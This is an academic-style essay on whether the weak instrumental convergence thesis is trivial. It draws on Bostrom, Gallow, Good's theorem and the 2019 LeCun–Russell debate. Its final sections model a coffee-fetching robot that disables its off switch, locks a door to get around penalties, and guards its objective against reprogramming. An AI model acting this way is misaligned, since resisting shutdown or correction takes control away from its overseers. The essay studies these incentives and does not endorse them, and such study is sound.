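# Whether the weak instrumental convergence thesis is trivially true or has real content

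## What the thesis says and what would make it trivial

Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different aims would find many of the same means useful. For example, staying alive and having money would help both a person who wants to cure a disease and a person who wants to win chess tournaments. Researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) argue that staying switched on and gaining more resources would probably help an advanced AI system achieve whatever it is trying to do. They distinguish final goals, which an agent wants for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it pursues because they help with a final goal. Survival is a final goal for most people, but it could be an instrumental goal for a machine that cared only about chess, because the machine would have to keep running to play more.

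The idea serves as a premise in arguments that advanced AI could be catastrophic for humanity. Hardly anyone denies its mildest version, but critics argue that this version is so close to true by definition that no one can use it to predict what an AI system will do. Defenders answer that it contains a substantive truth from which at least some predictions follow.

### Omohundro's drives and Bostrom's thesis

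The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the argument its first well-known form in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), a paper for a 2008 conference on general AI. He argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would have "drives" to improve themselves, protect their goals from alteration, protect themselves from harm, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. His stock example, in the transcript *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), is a robot that wants only to play chess. The robot can't play chess once it is unplugged, so letting that happen is very bad by its own standard, and it will try to stop anyone reaching for the plug. It will also try to get more computing power, because that would improve its play.

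The reasoning relies on a model of rational choice from economics, the expected utility maximiser. Such an agent gives each possible outcome a number for how well it serves the agent's goals, weights the number by the outcome's probability, and picks the act with the highest total. Omohundro expected advanced systems to come to resemble expected utility maximisers, because an agent that doesn't can waste its resources. For example, an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and never end up better off. The philosopher Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, models agents as expected utility maximisers but is sceptical of the argument that optimisation would make every agent one.

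Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its name and its standard wording. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he paired it with the orthogonality thesis, the claim that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit on what its final goals could be. A machine could be far more intelligent than any human and want only to count the grains of sand on a beach. If so, we can infer little about what a system wants from the fact that it is intelligent. Bostrom offered instrumental convergence as a way to still predict something about such a system.

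### Usefulness and pursuit

Bostrom states the thesis in one sentence with two parts, joined by the words "implying that". The first part is that attaining any of several things would raise the chance of an agent's goal being achieved, for a wide range of final goals and situations. The second is that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things. His candidates are self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, better thinking, better technology and more resources. He repeated the statement with small changes in his book *Superintelligence* (2014).

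The instrumental convergence thesis has two parts. The first, the usefulness claim, is that certain means would raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals. The second, the pursuit claim, is that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to seek those means. The weak instrumental convergence thesis is the usefulness claim alone.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow shows that the inference fails as it stands. Being a billionaire might well help him pursue his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he doesn't value the wealth more than the time it would take to get it, and he would probably fail anyway. Whether it makes sense to seek something depends on what the attempt requires, how likely it is to succeed and what else the agent could be doing.

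A resource can be useful to an agent without being worth pursuing, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an agent has a single goal and a 50 per cent chance of reaching it, and that a certain resource would raise the chance to 60 per cent. An attempt to get the resource succeeds three times in ten, and the effort it diverts lowers the agent's chance of reaching the goal by five percentage points whether or not the attempt succeeds. Trying then gives 0.3 × 0.60 + 0.7 × 0.50 − 0.05 = 0.48, so the agent does better to leave the resource alone. If the resource were just as useful but the attempt succeeded eight times in ten, trying would give 0.53 and the agent should go after it.

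Bostrom notes that an agent must weigh better technology against the resources needed to acquire it and learn to use it, and that an agent with access to reliable expert advice may have little use for intelligence of its own. He relies mainly on intelligence to connect a means being useful with an agent pursuing it, since a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise its instrumental reasons. This addresses agents that overlook a useful means, but not agents that consider one and decide it would take too much to obtain.

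Defenders of the thesis reply, in conversation reported by Gallow, that a superintelligent agent would find resources and technology much less costly to get than people do. He answers that a cost is something the agent does not want, so anyone who assumes low costs is already assuming something about its desires, which the orthogonality thesis forbids. This seems too quick, because time and effort taken away from the goal are costs on nearly any goal, and a more capable agent would presumably spend less of both. But Gallow is right that the defender needs a premise about costs that does not follow from the usefulness claim. He also points out that talk of incentives easily hides this need. Saying that an agent "will be incentivised" to get something may mean that having it would help or that trying to get it would be rational, and people tend to argue for the first and conclude the second.

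### Thorstad's ladder

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims of increasing strength. Goal Realization is the usefulness claim, and Goal Pursuit is the pursuit claim. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the strong thesis, is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to seek certain things to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Thorstad, a philosopher who doubts the usual arguments for AI catastrophe, holds that those arguments need the strong thesis.

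The stronger versions of the thesis differ from the weaker ones in two ways. First, Goal Realization is about single goals, while Goal Pursuit is about agents, who usually have several. Money would serve many of Thorstad's goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) makes the general point that survival can serve one of an agent's goals without serving the whole set, since another of those goals might be respect for what humans want. To tell whether survival serves the whole set, one would have to know which goals are in it and how much weight each has. The second difference is one of degree. Most people want a monthly salary, but few would seriously harm others for money, and very few want to rule the world.

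Many recent authors state only the weakest version of the thesis. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, define it as the claim that certain subgoals (getting resources, self-improvement, resisting shutdown) are useful for a wide variety of final goals. They add separately that one might therefore expect advanced systems to pursue these subgoals. Thorstad quotes similar wording from Leonard Dung and from a paper by Richard Ngo and Adam Bales. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) makes the stronger claim that such subgoals are useful for "almost any final goal", while *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026), a study of the language model OLMo-3, says more cautiously that such behaviour may be useful under some conditions. The weakest version is much easier to defend, but it takes a separate argument to show that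 systems would pursue these subgoals.

Carlsmith (2022) writes in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that power is extremely useful for accomplishing objectives "almost by definition", but also that instrumental convergence is "not a conceptual claim, but rather an empirical claim". These remarks are consistent because the first is about the usefulness of power and the second is about how AI systems behave. The claim he labels Instrumental Convergence is that if a capable AI system plans strategically in pursuit of objectives its designers did not intend, then by default one should expect it to seek power in unintended ways on at least some inputs. In his example of how this could be false, a system running an electrical grid schemes to send electricity only to town A but never considers any plan that involves gaining influence, perhaps because training steered it away from such plans.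 Carlsmith thinks this would be hard to arrange, but the possibility is enough to make the claim empirical.

### Four senses of "trivial"

Critics who call the weak thesis trivial may mean that it is true by definition, provable from elementary assumptions, obvious from experience, or true but uninformative about behaviour. Different things would count against the thesis under each of these charges.

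A tautology, such as "bachelors are unmarried", is true by the meaning of its words, so no observation could refute it. As Gallow points out, the weak thesis becomes a tautology if "power" means the ability to get what one wants at no cost. One can then object only that the definition misses what people were worried about. Money, electricity and continued operation can be described without mentioning anybody's goals, so one can ask whether they help and find that sometimes they do not. Omohundro set aside the goal of turning oneself off as "perverse", and Bales and colleagues mention the goal of doing nothing. Such exceptions support the view that the thesis has content, but "a wide range of final goals" is compatible with any number of them until somebody specifies how wide the range is. Omohundro's drives are similarly hard to refute, since he defines them as tendencies that will be present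 "unless explicitly counteracted". If a system shows no sign of a drive, a defender can suppose that something counteracted it.

*The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro's later restatement, reduces each drive to a conditional. The one for resources amounts to saying that if a machine wants to excel at chess, and extra resources would improve its game, then it should go after them. This is nearly a truth of logic, but it includes the factual claim that resources help as a premise and offers no support for it. The "should" also holds only when the benefits of trying to get the resources outweigh the downsides.

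Being provable from elementary assumptions is a different matter, and Bostrom gives a clear example in a footnote about information. Let $u(a,s)$ be the value of act $a$ when the facts are $s$. An agent that learns the facts before it chooses can expect $\mathbb{E}_s[\max_a u(a,s)]$, while one that must choose without learning them can expect $\max_a \mathbb{E}_s[u(a,s)]$. The first is never smaller, because an informed agent can always ignore what it has learned. The result holds for every goal expressible as a function $u$, so it is as convergent as a result could be. A critic could look for a mistake in the proof or, more usefully, for a case that its assumptions leave out. Bostrom mentions agents that value ignorance for its own sake, and situations where others can see what an agent knows and treat it differently as a result. The theorems that aim to show that most goals favour power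 are a far more ambitious attempt of this kind, and they can be challenged in the same two ways.

Everyone also knows from experience that money is useful and that staying alive helps in getting things done. This claim may be boring, but it could have been false, and observation bears on it directly. Bostrom himself collects awkward cases. The larva of the sea squirt swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and digests part of its brain, which it no longer much needs. Handloom weavers had good reasons to oppose mechanised looms. A few such cases don't overturn the claim, which would take whole families of goals or environments in which extra resources or continued existence made no difference. A more serious weakness is that people learned that money and survival are useful by watching evolved creatures who need food and have rivals. Bales and colleagues report the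 AI researcher Ben Goertzel's complaint that the thesis seems plausible only because we picture machines as being like ourselves.

None of this settles whether the thesis predicts anything. The information result takes one line to prove, yet it supports the prediction that an agent offered free information will have no reason to refuse it, those exceptions aside. It is equally certain that money is useful, but that leaves open whether Gallow will try to get more of it. Alexander Turner, who co-wrote the best-known of the power theorems, explains why in *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology*. Imagine a man in a long hallway with a few minutes to spare. One end leads through a one-way door to a room of bananas, the other to a room of apples. The layout of the building prevents him from eating both, but which he eats, or whether he stays in the hallway, depends on him and can't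 be learned by studying the building.

Bales and colleagues add that a means can be useful for most possible goals but useless for the goals that real AI systems have, in which case the thesis would be true but irrelevant. Tarsney finds "an element of truth" in the claim that power is a convergent instrumental goal, but thinks it may have "limited predictive utility" because we often cannot tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing something about its final goals.

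The charge of triviality can be tested, and it fails if someone who knows nothing about an agent's final goals can predict its choices better with the thesis than without it. Bostrom believed this was possible, up to a point. He expected a superintelligent machine to pursue the convergent means, but he warned in the same paper that it might do so in ways we had never thought of.

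## Power defined so that it cannot fail to help

### Free birthday candles

The thesis is easiest to dismiss as trivial when "power" means the ability to get what one wants at no cost, because power is then useful by definition. Gallow objects that cost-free birthday candles are useful in the same sense, since an agent with no interest in candles loses nothing by having them and an agent with a cake to decorate gains something. The same goes for a cost-free ability to dance the Macarena. Yet nobody infers that superintelligent machines will by default acquire candles or dance the Macarena.

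Power in this sense does every agent some good, whereas free candles merely do most agents no harm. But the definition achieves this only by letting power be a different thing for each agent. For an agent that wants to hold the world's largest birthday party, candles are power. For one that wants to count the grains of sand on a beach, power is more like good eyesight and a quiet beach. We therefore have to know an agent's goals to predict what it would go after, and the appeal of instrumental convergence was that we could make such predictions without knowing them. Gallow adds that if we don't know an agent's ends, we have no reason to think that its "power" would come at humanity's expense. People who worry about AI seeking power have in mind money, computing hardware and control over institutions, where one party's gain is often another's loss.

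In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Schelling (1956) made a similar complaint about the phrase "bargaining power". He granted that the advantage in a negotiation goes to the powerful if this means only that "negotiations are won by those who win". If it means that intelligence, money or physical strength is an advantage, it is a claim about the world, and Schelling thought it was often false.

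### A longer menu

Some researchers define power instead as having more options available. This looks like an improvement, because one can often list what an agent is able to do without knowing what it wants. There is also a short proof that more options never hurt. Let $A$ be a set of options, let $B$ be a larger set that includes everything in $A$, and let $u(x)$ be the value of option $x$ by the agent's own goals. If $a$ is the best option in $A$, then $a$ is also in $B$, so the best option in $B$ is worth at least as much as $a$:

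$$A \subseteq B \;\Rightarrow\; \max_{x\in B} u(x)\;\ge\; u(a)=\max_{x\in A} u(x).$$

This holds for any $u$, and so for any goal. But the inequality allows for a tie. If $A$ already contains the agent's favourite option, the options that $B$ adds are worth nothing to it, and it has no reason to make any effort to get from $A$ to $B$. The proof also requires $B$ to contain all of $A$, and real gains in wealth or position rarely work like that. A person who wins a fortune can buy a yacht, but can no longer live a life in which nobody asks them for money. When neither set contains the other, we need another way to compare them, such as the kind of counting used in the theorems about Markov decision processes.

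Even when $B$ does contain $A$, some assumptions are not visible in the notation: an option's value doesn't depend on what else is on offer, the agent finds and takes the best option without using up time or other resources, and the rest of the world stays the same as the set grows. If any of these fails, an agent can do worse with more options.

Finding the best option takes time, and Gallow remarks that there is nothing irrational about wanting to choose from a curated list. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a restaurant offers five dishes, the best worth 10 to a diner, and that considering each dish reduces the diner's total by 0.05. The diner ends up with 10 − 0.25 = 9.75. A second restaurant offers the same five dishes and forty-five others, and its best dish is worth 11. A diner who reads the whole menu there ends up with 11 − 2.50 = 8.50. This diner could still get 9.75 by considering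 only the original five dishes, but only if something marks them out. Otherwise the diner has to search for them, which the short menu made unnecessary. A machine that thinks very fast would presumably lose less in this way than a person.

Temptation makes the value of an option depend on what else is on the menu. Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, model someone who in the morning prefers a vegetarian lunch to a hamburger, but who will crave the hamburger at lunchtime if it is available. Each dish $x$ has a value $u(x)$, which is what it is worth when it is the only thing on the menu, and a degree of temptation $v(x)$. They show that four axioms about a person's preferences between menus are equivalent to valuing a menu $A$ by the formula

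$$U(A)=\max_{x\in A}\,[u(x)+v(x)]-\max_{y\in A} v(y).$$

At lunch the person eats the dish with the highest $u+v$. The menu is worth that dish's $u$ minus the effort of resisting the most tempting dish, which equals the gap between the two dishes' $v$. Suppose the vegetarian dish has $u=5$ and $v=0$, and the hamburger has $u=2$ and $v=2$. A menu with only the vegetarian dish is worth 5, and one with only the hamburger is worth 2. With both on the menu, the person still eats the vegetarian dish, since 5 beats 4, but is worse off than if it were the only dish, because the menu is worth only 5 − 2 = 3. If the hamburger's $v$ rises to 4, the person gives in and eats it, and having both dishes is no better than having the hamburger alone.

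Some people do seem to behave like this. In the lab experiment *Eliciting Temptation and Self-Control Through Menu Choices*, subjects worked on a tedious task, with reading a story as the temptation. They first stated their preferences between menus with and without access to the story. A random mechanism then decided whether they got what they preferred, so some people who wanted the story out of reach had to face it anyway. A quarter to a third of the subjects were of the type Gul and Pesendorfer describe, who want the option gone even though they expect to resist it.

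A defender of the thesis can answer that a chess machine need not have cravings. An ordinary expected utility maximiser judges a menu by its best item and has nothing corresponding to $v$. This is fair, but it narrows the claim to one kind of agent, and whether a given AI system is that kind of agent is an empirical question.

### Tied hands

An agent with no cravings and unlimited time to think can still be worse off with more options, if others react to what it is able to do. Schelling's example is a buyer who wants to pay no more than $16,000 for a house that is worth $20,000 to him. If the seller knows what it is worth to him, the seller is unlikely to believe that $16,000 is his limit. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. At $17,000 the house would now cost him $22,000 in all, more than it is worth to him,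 so he would walk away. Once the seller sees this, the seller has to choose between $16,000 and no sale.

The argument about larger sets wrongly implies that the bet is a mistake, because it takes the seller's offers as fixed. Before the bet, the buyer could have bought at $16,000, or at $18,000 with $2,000 to spare. After it, he can buy only at $16,000 without losing money, and he has gained no new way of buying the house. But the seller decides what to ask for based on what the buyer could accept, so a buyer who can't accept a high price gets a better offer.

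Schelling gives other cases in which lacking some power is an advantage. Union officials stir up their members before a wage negotiation, perhaps to show management that they can no longer settle for less. Someone who can't receive messages has an advantage, because nobody can deter them by announcing a commitment. Intelligence and resources, both on Bostrom's list of convergent means, can be a handicap too. A threat of mutual destruction does not deter an adversary too unintelligent to understand it, and a government that can't collect its own taxes may receive aid that a more capable one would not. Schelling claims only that these qualities are not universal advantages, which is compatible with the weak thesis, since it covers only "a wide range" of goals and situations. But the agents in his cases have ordinary goals. The house buyer wants to save money, as almost anyone in his place would.

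The number of options the buyer has cannot explain why he won. He did have one option that other buyers lacked, which was to place the bet, and Schelling himself describes bargaining power as the power to bind oneself. But a further option, to cancel the bet whenever he liked, would hurt him, because the seller would hold out for $19,000, knowing that the buyer would cancel and pay. Schelling notes that the seller can try to bring this about by offering the third party a modest sum to release the buyer. One could still insist that the buyer has more power after the bet because he gets the house for less, but that again defines power as whatever makes people win.

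### Free information

Knowledge perhaps has the best claim of any convergent means to a proof. Bostrom's footnote about the informed agent rests on a result that the statistician I. J. Good published in a three-page note in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, explains that Good was answering a question from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. Suppose one probability that a horse will win is based only on who is riding it, and another is based on much more evidence. If each is correct relative to its evidence, why should anyone prefer to bet on the second? Good's answer was that an agent who can make a cost-free observation before choosing will always expect to do at least as well as one who chooses straight away. Torsell shows that others had anticipated Good, including Frank Ramsey in an unpublished note, the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson in 1931 and L. J. Savage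 in 1954.

In a simple example of the theorem, an agent faces a 40 per cent chance of rain. Carrying an umbrella is worth 0.7 whatever the weather. Leaving it at home is worth 1 if the day is dry and 0 if it is wet, so its expected value is 0.6. Without a forecast, the agent should carry the umbrella, for 0.7. With a free and perfect forecast, the agent carries it only on wet days and can expect 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.88. The forecast is therefore worth 0.18. If getting the forecast lowered the agent's payoff by 0.2, the expected value would be 0.68, and the agent should do without it.

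Good's theorem is the argument about larger sets, applied to plans. An agent with no forecast can choose between two plans, always carry and always leave. An agent with a forecast can still follow either plan by ignoring the forecast, and can also follow two plans that depend on it: carry if the forecast is for rain and leave otherwise, worth 0.88, or do the reverse, worth 0.42. The larger set contains the smaller one, so its best plan is at least as good as the smaller set's best.

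The extra plans add nothing when the same act is best whatever the agent observes. For example, when a forecast that is right 60 per cent of the time predicts a dry day, the chance of a dry day rises from 60 to about 69 per cent. Leaving the umbrella is then worth about 0.69, still less than the 0.7 from carrying it. The agent carries the umbrella whatever the forecast, so the forecast is informative but worth nothing to it. A forecast that is right 80 per cent of the time does change what the agent does, and is worth about 0.09.

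Good attached the condition "provided that the cost is negligible". Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, explain that "free" has to exclude costs of money, time and opportunity, and that making the observation must not affect anything on which the success of the agent's acts depends. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, illustrates this second requirement with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to check, which leaves it useless when he needs it. Skyrms adds that the agent must be certain that it will update its beliefs correctly and then act on them sensibly, because a compulsive loser who would learn the facts and then pick the worst act would do better not to learn them.

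Ahmed and Salow argue that the theorem may even be false, though its many conditions make it look like a platitude. Imagine a clock with one hand and sixty possible positions, none of them marked. You can tell at a glance where the hand is to within one position, so if it points to 53, you learn only that it points to 52, 53 or 54. Someone offers you a bet that the position is odd and another that it is even, each costing 60 cents and paying a dollar. Before you look, each bet has a 50% chance of winning, so you should refuse both. But if you look when the hand is at 53, two of the three possible positions are even, so you buy the bet on even and lose. The same happens wherever the hand is, because the neighbours of an odd position are even and vice versa. Since you can foresee this, you do better not to look.

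The loss here depends on the disputed idea that people can have evidence without knowing exactly what their evidence is, and not on the effort or expense of looking or on another agent. If you could tell that your evidence was precisely "52, 53 or 54", you could work out that the hand was at 53, because no other position gives that evidence. Ahmed and Salow admit that it is natural to think people can always tell what their evidence is, but they argue that a theorem that depends on how this dispute is settled is not a platitude.

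### Paying not to know

Other agents can make information harmful, just as they can make options harmful. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz describes a choice between a black box and a white one. A psychologist has worked out which box you would take if you had no evidence in favour of either, and has put a dollar in it. Somebody who saw where the dollar went offers you a note naming the box, and you are 90 per cent confident that the note is right. If you don't read it, you are certain to get the dollar, because you will take the box the psychologist predicted. If you do read it, you will take the box it names, and your expected winnings fall to 90 cents. The note is free and very probably true, but reading it makes your choice depend on the note instead of on the inclination the psychologist predicted.

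Gallow's case, Pay for Ignorance, goes further, because its agent gives up nearly everything it could gain to avoid learning something. The agent is artificial and wants only paperclips. At the second of two stages, it can either hand over one paperclip or keep it. Yesterday its testers analysed its program to predict which it would do, and they awarded it 100 paperclips in advance if they predicted that it would hand the paperclip over. The agent knows that their predictions are never wrong. At the first stage, it can give them 90 paperclips to keep the prediction secret. Otherwise, they tell it what they predicted.

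Suppose the agent declines to pay and hears the prediction. The 100 paperclips are now either there or not, and handing over another one would only lose it, so the agent keeps it. The testers foresaw this and awarded nothing, so the agent ends up with 0. Now suppose it pays the 90 paperclips and doesn't hear the prediction. Gallow has the agent follow evidential decision theory, which tells it to do whatever it would be most glad to learn it had done. It would be most glad to learn that it had handed over the paperclip, since that would mean the testers had predicted this and awarded the 100. So it hands the paperclip over and ends up with 100 − 1 − 90 = 9. Since 9 is better than 0, the agent pays 90 paperclips to avoid hearing a prediction it could have heard for free. Gallow says he could make the same points about an agent that follows causal decision theory, the main rival view, which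 judges acts by what they would bring about.

Whether this is rational depends on how an agent should make decisions that unfold in stages. The agent just described is a sophisticated chooser, as the orthodox view recommends. It predicts what it will do later and takes that as given. On the less orthodox view, resolute choice, an agent should settle on the best plan at the outset and stick to it even when a later step no longer looks worthwhile. A resolute agent gives up nothing at the first stage, hears the prediction, still hands over its one paperclip and ends up with 99. So does a sophisticated agent that can bind its future self. The ability to bind itself is therefore worth 90 paperclips to the sophisticated agent, just as it was worth money to Schelling's buyer.

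Nobody can predict a person perfectly, so the case looks like a puzzle for philosophers. It may be less far-fetched for a computer program, since its developers can copy it and run the copy through the same choice beforehand.

### Who sets the price

A standard defense of the value of information against all such cases is that they involve a hidden cost of learning. Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* describes this defense as lore among Bayesians, who hold that rational agents choose by expected utility and revise their probabilities as evidence comes in. For some cases the defense is plainly right. Another of Schwarz's examples is a crime novel that you would enjoy for its suspense. A plot summary is free, but reading it spoils the novel, and it is natural to call that a cost. One could stretch this defense to Pay for Ignorance and say that hearing the prediction costs the agent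 the 9 paperclips it would otherwise have had. But if anything about learning that leaves the agent worse off counts as a cost, then "free information never hurts" is trivially true, like the claim about birthday candles.

The way to avoid this is to say beforehand what counts as a cost, in terms that do not mention the agent's goals, such as money, hours, electricity or whether anyone else can see. One might claim that an agent will accept relevant information whenever doing so takes no money or time and nobody else can see. This claim can be false, and in the case of the crime novel it is. It also supports a prediction about an agent whose goals are unknown, though a modest one, since it covers only information that takes almost nothing to get.

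Most things worth having require more than a negligible sacrifice, so predicting whether an agent will pursue them requires knowing how large the benefit is. For the umbrella carrier, a perfect forecast is worth 0.18, so we can predict that it will accept any smaller loss to get one. But that figure depends on the agent's values and the chance of rain. If carrying the umbrella were worth 0.95 to it instead of 0.7, the same forecast would be worth only 0.03. Someone who knows nothing about the agent's goals can tell that the benefit is not negative, but not whether it outweighs a given sacrifice. When other agents can see and respond, even the sign of the benefit is uncertain, as in the example of the house buyer.

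The near-tautology therefore gains content only when we add facts about what the agent gives up by using a means, who is watching, and roughly how much the agent has at stake. Tarsney tries to get more content without assuming particular goals. He defines power by the prospects that a position leaves open and asks how those prospects would rank under most possible goals. The relevant facts are easy to specify for a robot that is sent to fetch coffee and has an off switch. We can ask what the robot would lose by leaving the switch alone.

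## The coffee-fetching robot

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, gave the best-known example of a machine that would protect itself without caring about its life. His 2016 Scientific American article *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* describes a robot whose only instruction is to fetch coffee. Like Omohundro's chess robot, it can't do its job once it is off, so it has a strong incentive to disable its off switch, or even to kill anyone who might interfere. Russell called the wish to go on existing a "logical consequence" of having a purpose. The example later set off a public argument about how well it applies to real machines.

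### The exchange of 2019

In the autumn of 2019, Yann LeCun, a neural network pioneer at Facebook, posted a link to an opinion piece he had written for Scientific American with the neuroscientist Tony Zador. *Don't Fear the Terminator* argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two went together in our own evolution. It said that AI systems did not evolve, so they never needed a survival instinct and can serve whatever goals we give them. Elliot Olds replied in a comment that the worry does not depend on instinct, because an AI told to make as much money as possible on the stock market would resist shutdown for the same reason as the coffee robot.

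In the comments that Ben Pace copied to the forum LessWrong as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, Russell describes a toy Markov decision process, a model in which an agent's choices move it between states that carry rewards. The robot's only reward comes from fetching the coffee. A human has some chance, however small, of switching the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. The best solution then includes pressing the button. Russell added that LeCun could not answer this point because it was "a simple mathematical observation".

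LeCun said he understood the argument but thought it relevant only in a fantasy world where people clever enough to build superintelligent machines are foolish enough to give them bad objectives without safeguards. He compared it to warning that cars without brakes will kill people. He also pointed out that the robot has no more reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee. If the safeguards failed, he said, people could still physically attack the machine or build a second one solely to neutralise it.

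Zador doubted that killing the human was the best solution, because humans might retaliate, and a robot too powerful to fear retaliation could instead put a force field around its off switch. Russell replied that this was like denying that 2 + 2 = 4 because the answer would be different if one of the 2s were a 3. Zador answered that killing the human was more like solving X + Y = 4 with X = 642 and Y = −638, which is correct but not a solution anyone would expect.

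Zador has a good case against expecting murder in particular. But his force field would also keep the robot running, and Russell replied that one of the things he wants to avoid is a robot nobody can ever switch off. We can predict much more confidently that the robot will protect its own operation than that it will kill someone to do so.

### What disabling the switch is worth

The toy problem is easier to judge with numbers. Let the coffee be worth 1 to the robot and failure worth 0. If the robot leaves its switch alone, there is a chance $p$ that somebody switches it off before it gets the coffee. If it disables the switch, it is sure to get the coffee but pays a cost $c$. Designers may also subtract a penalty $d$ from its reward for disabling the switch. Leaving the switch alone is worth $1-p$ and disabling it is worth $1-c-d$, so the robot disables it exactly when

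$$p > c + d.$$

With $p = 0.05$ and no penalty, the robot disables the switch if the cost is below 0.05 and leaves it alone if the cost is above 0.05. Small changes in any of the three numbers can reverse the choice:

| Chance of switch-off ($p$) | Cost ($c$) | Penalty ($d$) | Value of leaving the switch | Value of disabling it | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.95 | 1.00 | disables |
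| 0.05 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.98 | disables |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | leaves alone |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.98 | leaves alone |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.90 | disables |
| 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.88 | leaves alone |
| 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.88 | disables |

Russell's version assumes no cost and no penalty, which is why he could write "however small". Even a slight cost makes that claim false. Suppose pressing the button takes one step and the robot values coffee 1 per cent less for each step it has to wait. Then $c = 0.01$, and a robot with a 0.5 per cent chance of being switched off should fetch the coffee without pressing the button. In a magazine interview that LeCun quoted in the thread, Russell said the robot will kill you if you threaten it, because "any risk to the coffee has to be countered". That is true only if the cost is zero. His milder remark just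 before that, that the robot has a reason to preserve its existence, requires only that $p$ is above zero.

No observation of robots could refute the inequality, because it follows by arithmetic from how we defined the agent. If somebody built a coffee robot, measured $p$ at 0.05 and $c$ at 0.02, and found that it left its switch alone, we should conclude that it was not maximising its expected coffee. The claims that could turn out false are that a particular machine has a goal like this, chooses by expected value, knows about the switch, and could disable it with little effort.

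Still, we can use the inequality to predict something without knowing the goal. Suppose the only downside of tampering with the switch is a chance $c$ of ruining the errand, perhaps because the robot damages itself or because people notice and stop it. The robot then compares a success rate of $1-p$ if it leaves the switch alone with $1-c$ if it tampers. The comparison is the same whether the errand is to fetch coffee or deliver the post, and however much the robot values it. If Zador is right that people would retaliate, and they would succeed one time in five, then tampering gives the robot a 0.80 chance of success, against 0.95 for leaving the switch alone. The prediction requires that the errand either succeeds or fails and that the robot cares about nothing else. If tampering would also injure someone and the robot cares about that, we need to know how much an injury matters to it compared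 with coffee.

LeCun's remark about the delivered coffee fits the same calculation. After delivery, the robot gains nothing by disabling the switch, so any penalty for doing so is enough to make it leave the switch alone. This holds for a single errand, but a robot that must fetch one coffee a day for a hundred days, and faces a single 5 per cent chance on the first morning of being switched off for good, would give up as many as five coffees to remove that chance.

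He also claimed that instrumental goals drive behaviour much more weakly than built-in ones, and cited the orangutan as an intelligent animal that does not try to dominate others. For the coffee robot this is partly right. Its motive to protect itself is worth $p$ times the value of the coffee, and so never more than the coffee itself, whereas a built-in fear of death could be as strong as its designers made it. But even a weak motive determines what the robot does if nothing opposes it, and a robot that cares only about coffee has no reason not to protect itself unless doing so would interfere with getting the coffee.

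### Adding a penalty

Since $p$ can't be larger than 1, a penalty greater than the value of the coffee would stop this robot from disabling its switch whatever the chance of being switched off. But a penalty applies only to the acts its designers thought of. Suppose the robot can also lock the kitchen door so that nobody reaches the switch in time, which reduces the value of the outcome by 0.03 and carries no penalty. Locking the door is worth 0.97 and leaving the switch alone is worth 0.95, so the robot locks the door. If the designers then penalise locking doors, the robot uses the next best method. The designers succeed once every method that reduces the value by less than 0.05 carries a large enough penalty. A simple robot might have few such methods, but a more capable one would find more of them, with smaller reductions in value.

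Russell made this reply in general terms in a 2020 conversation with the psychologist Steven Pinker, published by the Future of Life Institute. He accepted that adding terms to the objective reduces the risk, but said that an objective with a thousand terms would probably still omit a million that its designers should have included. No list of human values includes the colour of the sky, because nobody is proposing to change it, yet many people would be upset if a machine turned it orange with pink stripes. A powerful optimiser will typically push whatever the list omits to an extreme if that helps with what the list includes. Pinker objected that real products never have just one goal. A car, for example, has brakes and a catalytic converter as well as an engine. Russell answered that many goals are equivalent to one, because together they rank possible futures, and that ranking can still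 be wrong.

Another idea is to reward the robot for being switched off, to make up for the lost coffee. If the reward is worth less than 1 and disabling the switch has no downside for the robot, the robot still disables it. If the reward is worth more than 1, the robot prefers being switched off to fetching coffee, and will switch itself off if it can. At exactly 1, it is indifferent. This matches a result that *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) attributes to earlier work by Soares and colleagues, in which such adjustments at best made a robot indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

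LeCun put more weight on being able to correct the objective later, because designers can't foresee all its effects. He gave the example of Facebook, which stopped maximising clicks when it saw the bad effects. Russell thought the example supported his own side, because Facebook had put the wrong objective into a system that reaches billions of people. LeCun regarded the episode as the ordinary way societies correct mistakes. He suggested that they really disagreed about the risk of producing powerful systems whose objectives were bad and "(somehow) un-modifiable". The toy problem shows one way a system could become un-modifiable. A robot whose only objective is to fetch coffee has as much reason to prevent a 5 per cent chance of being reprogrammed to fetch tea as a 5 per cent chance of being switched off. LeCun's remedy therefore works on a system that does not act to protect its objective,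 or that can't do so easily.

### A switch that carries information

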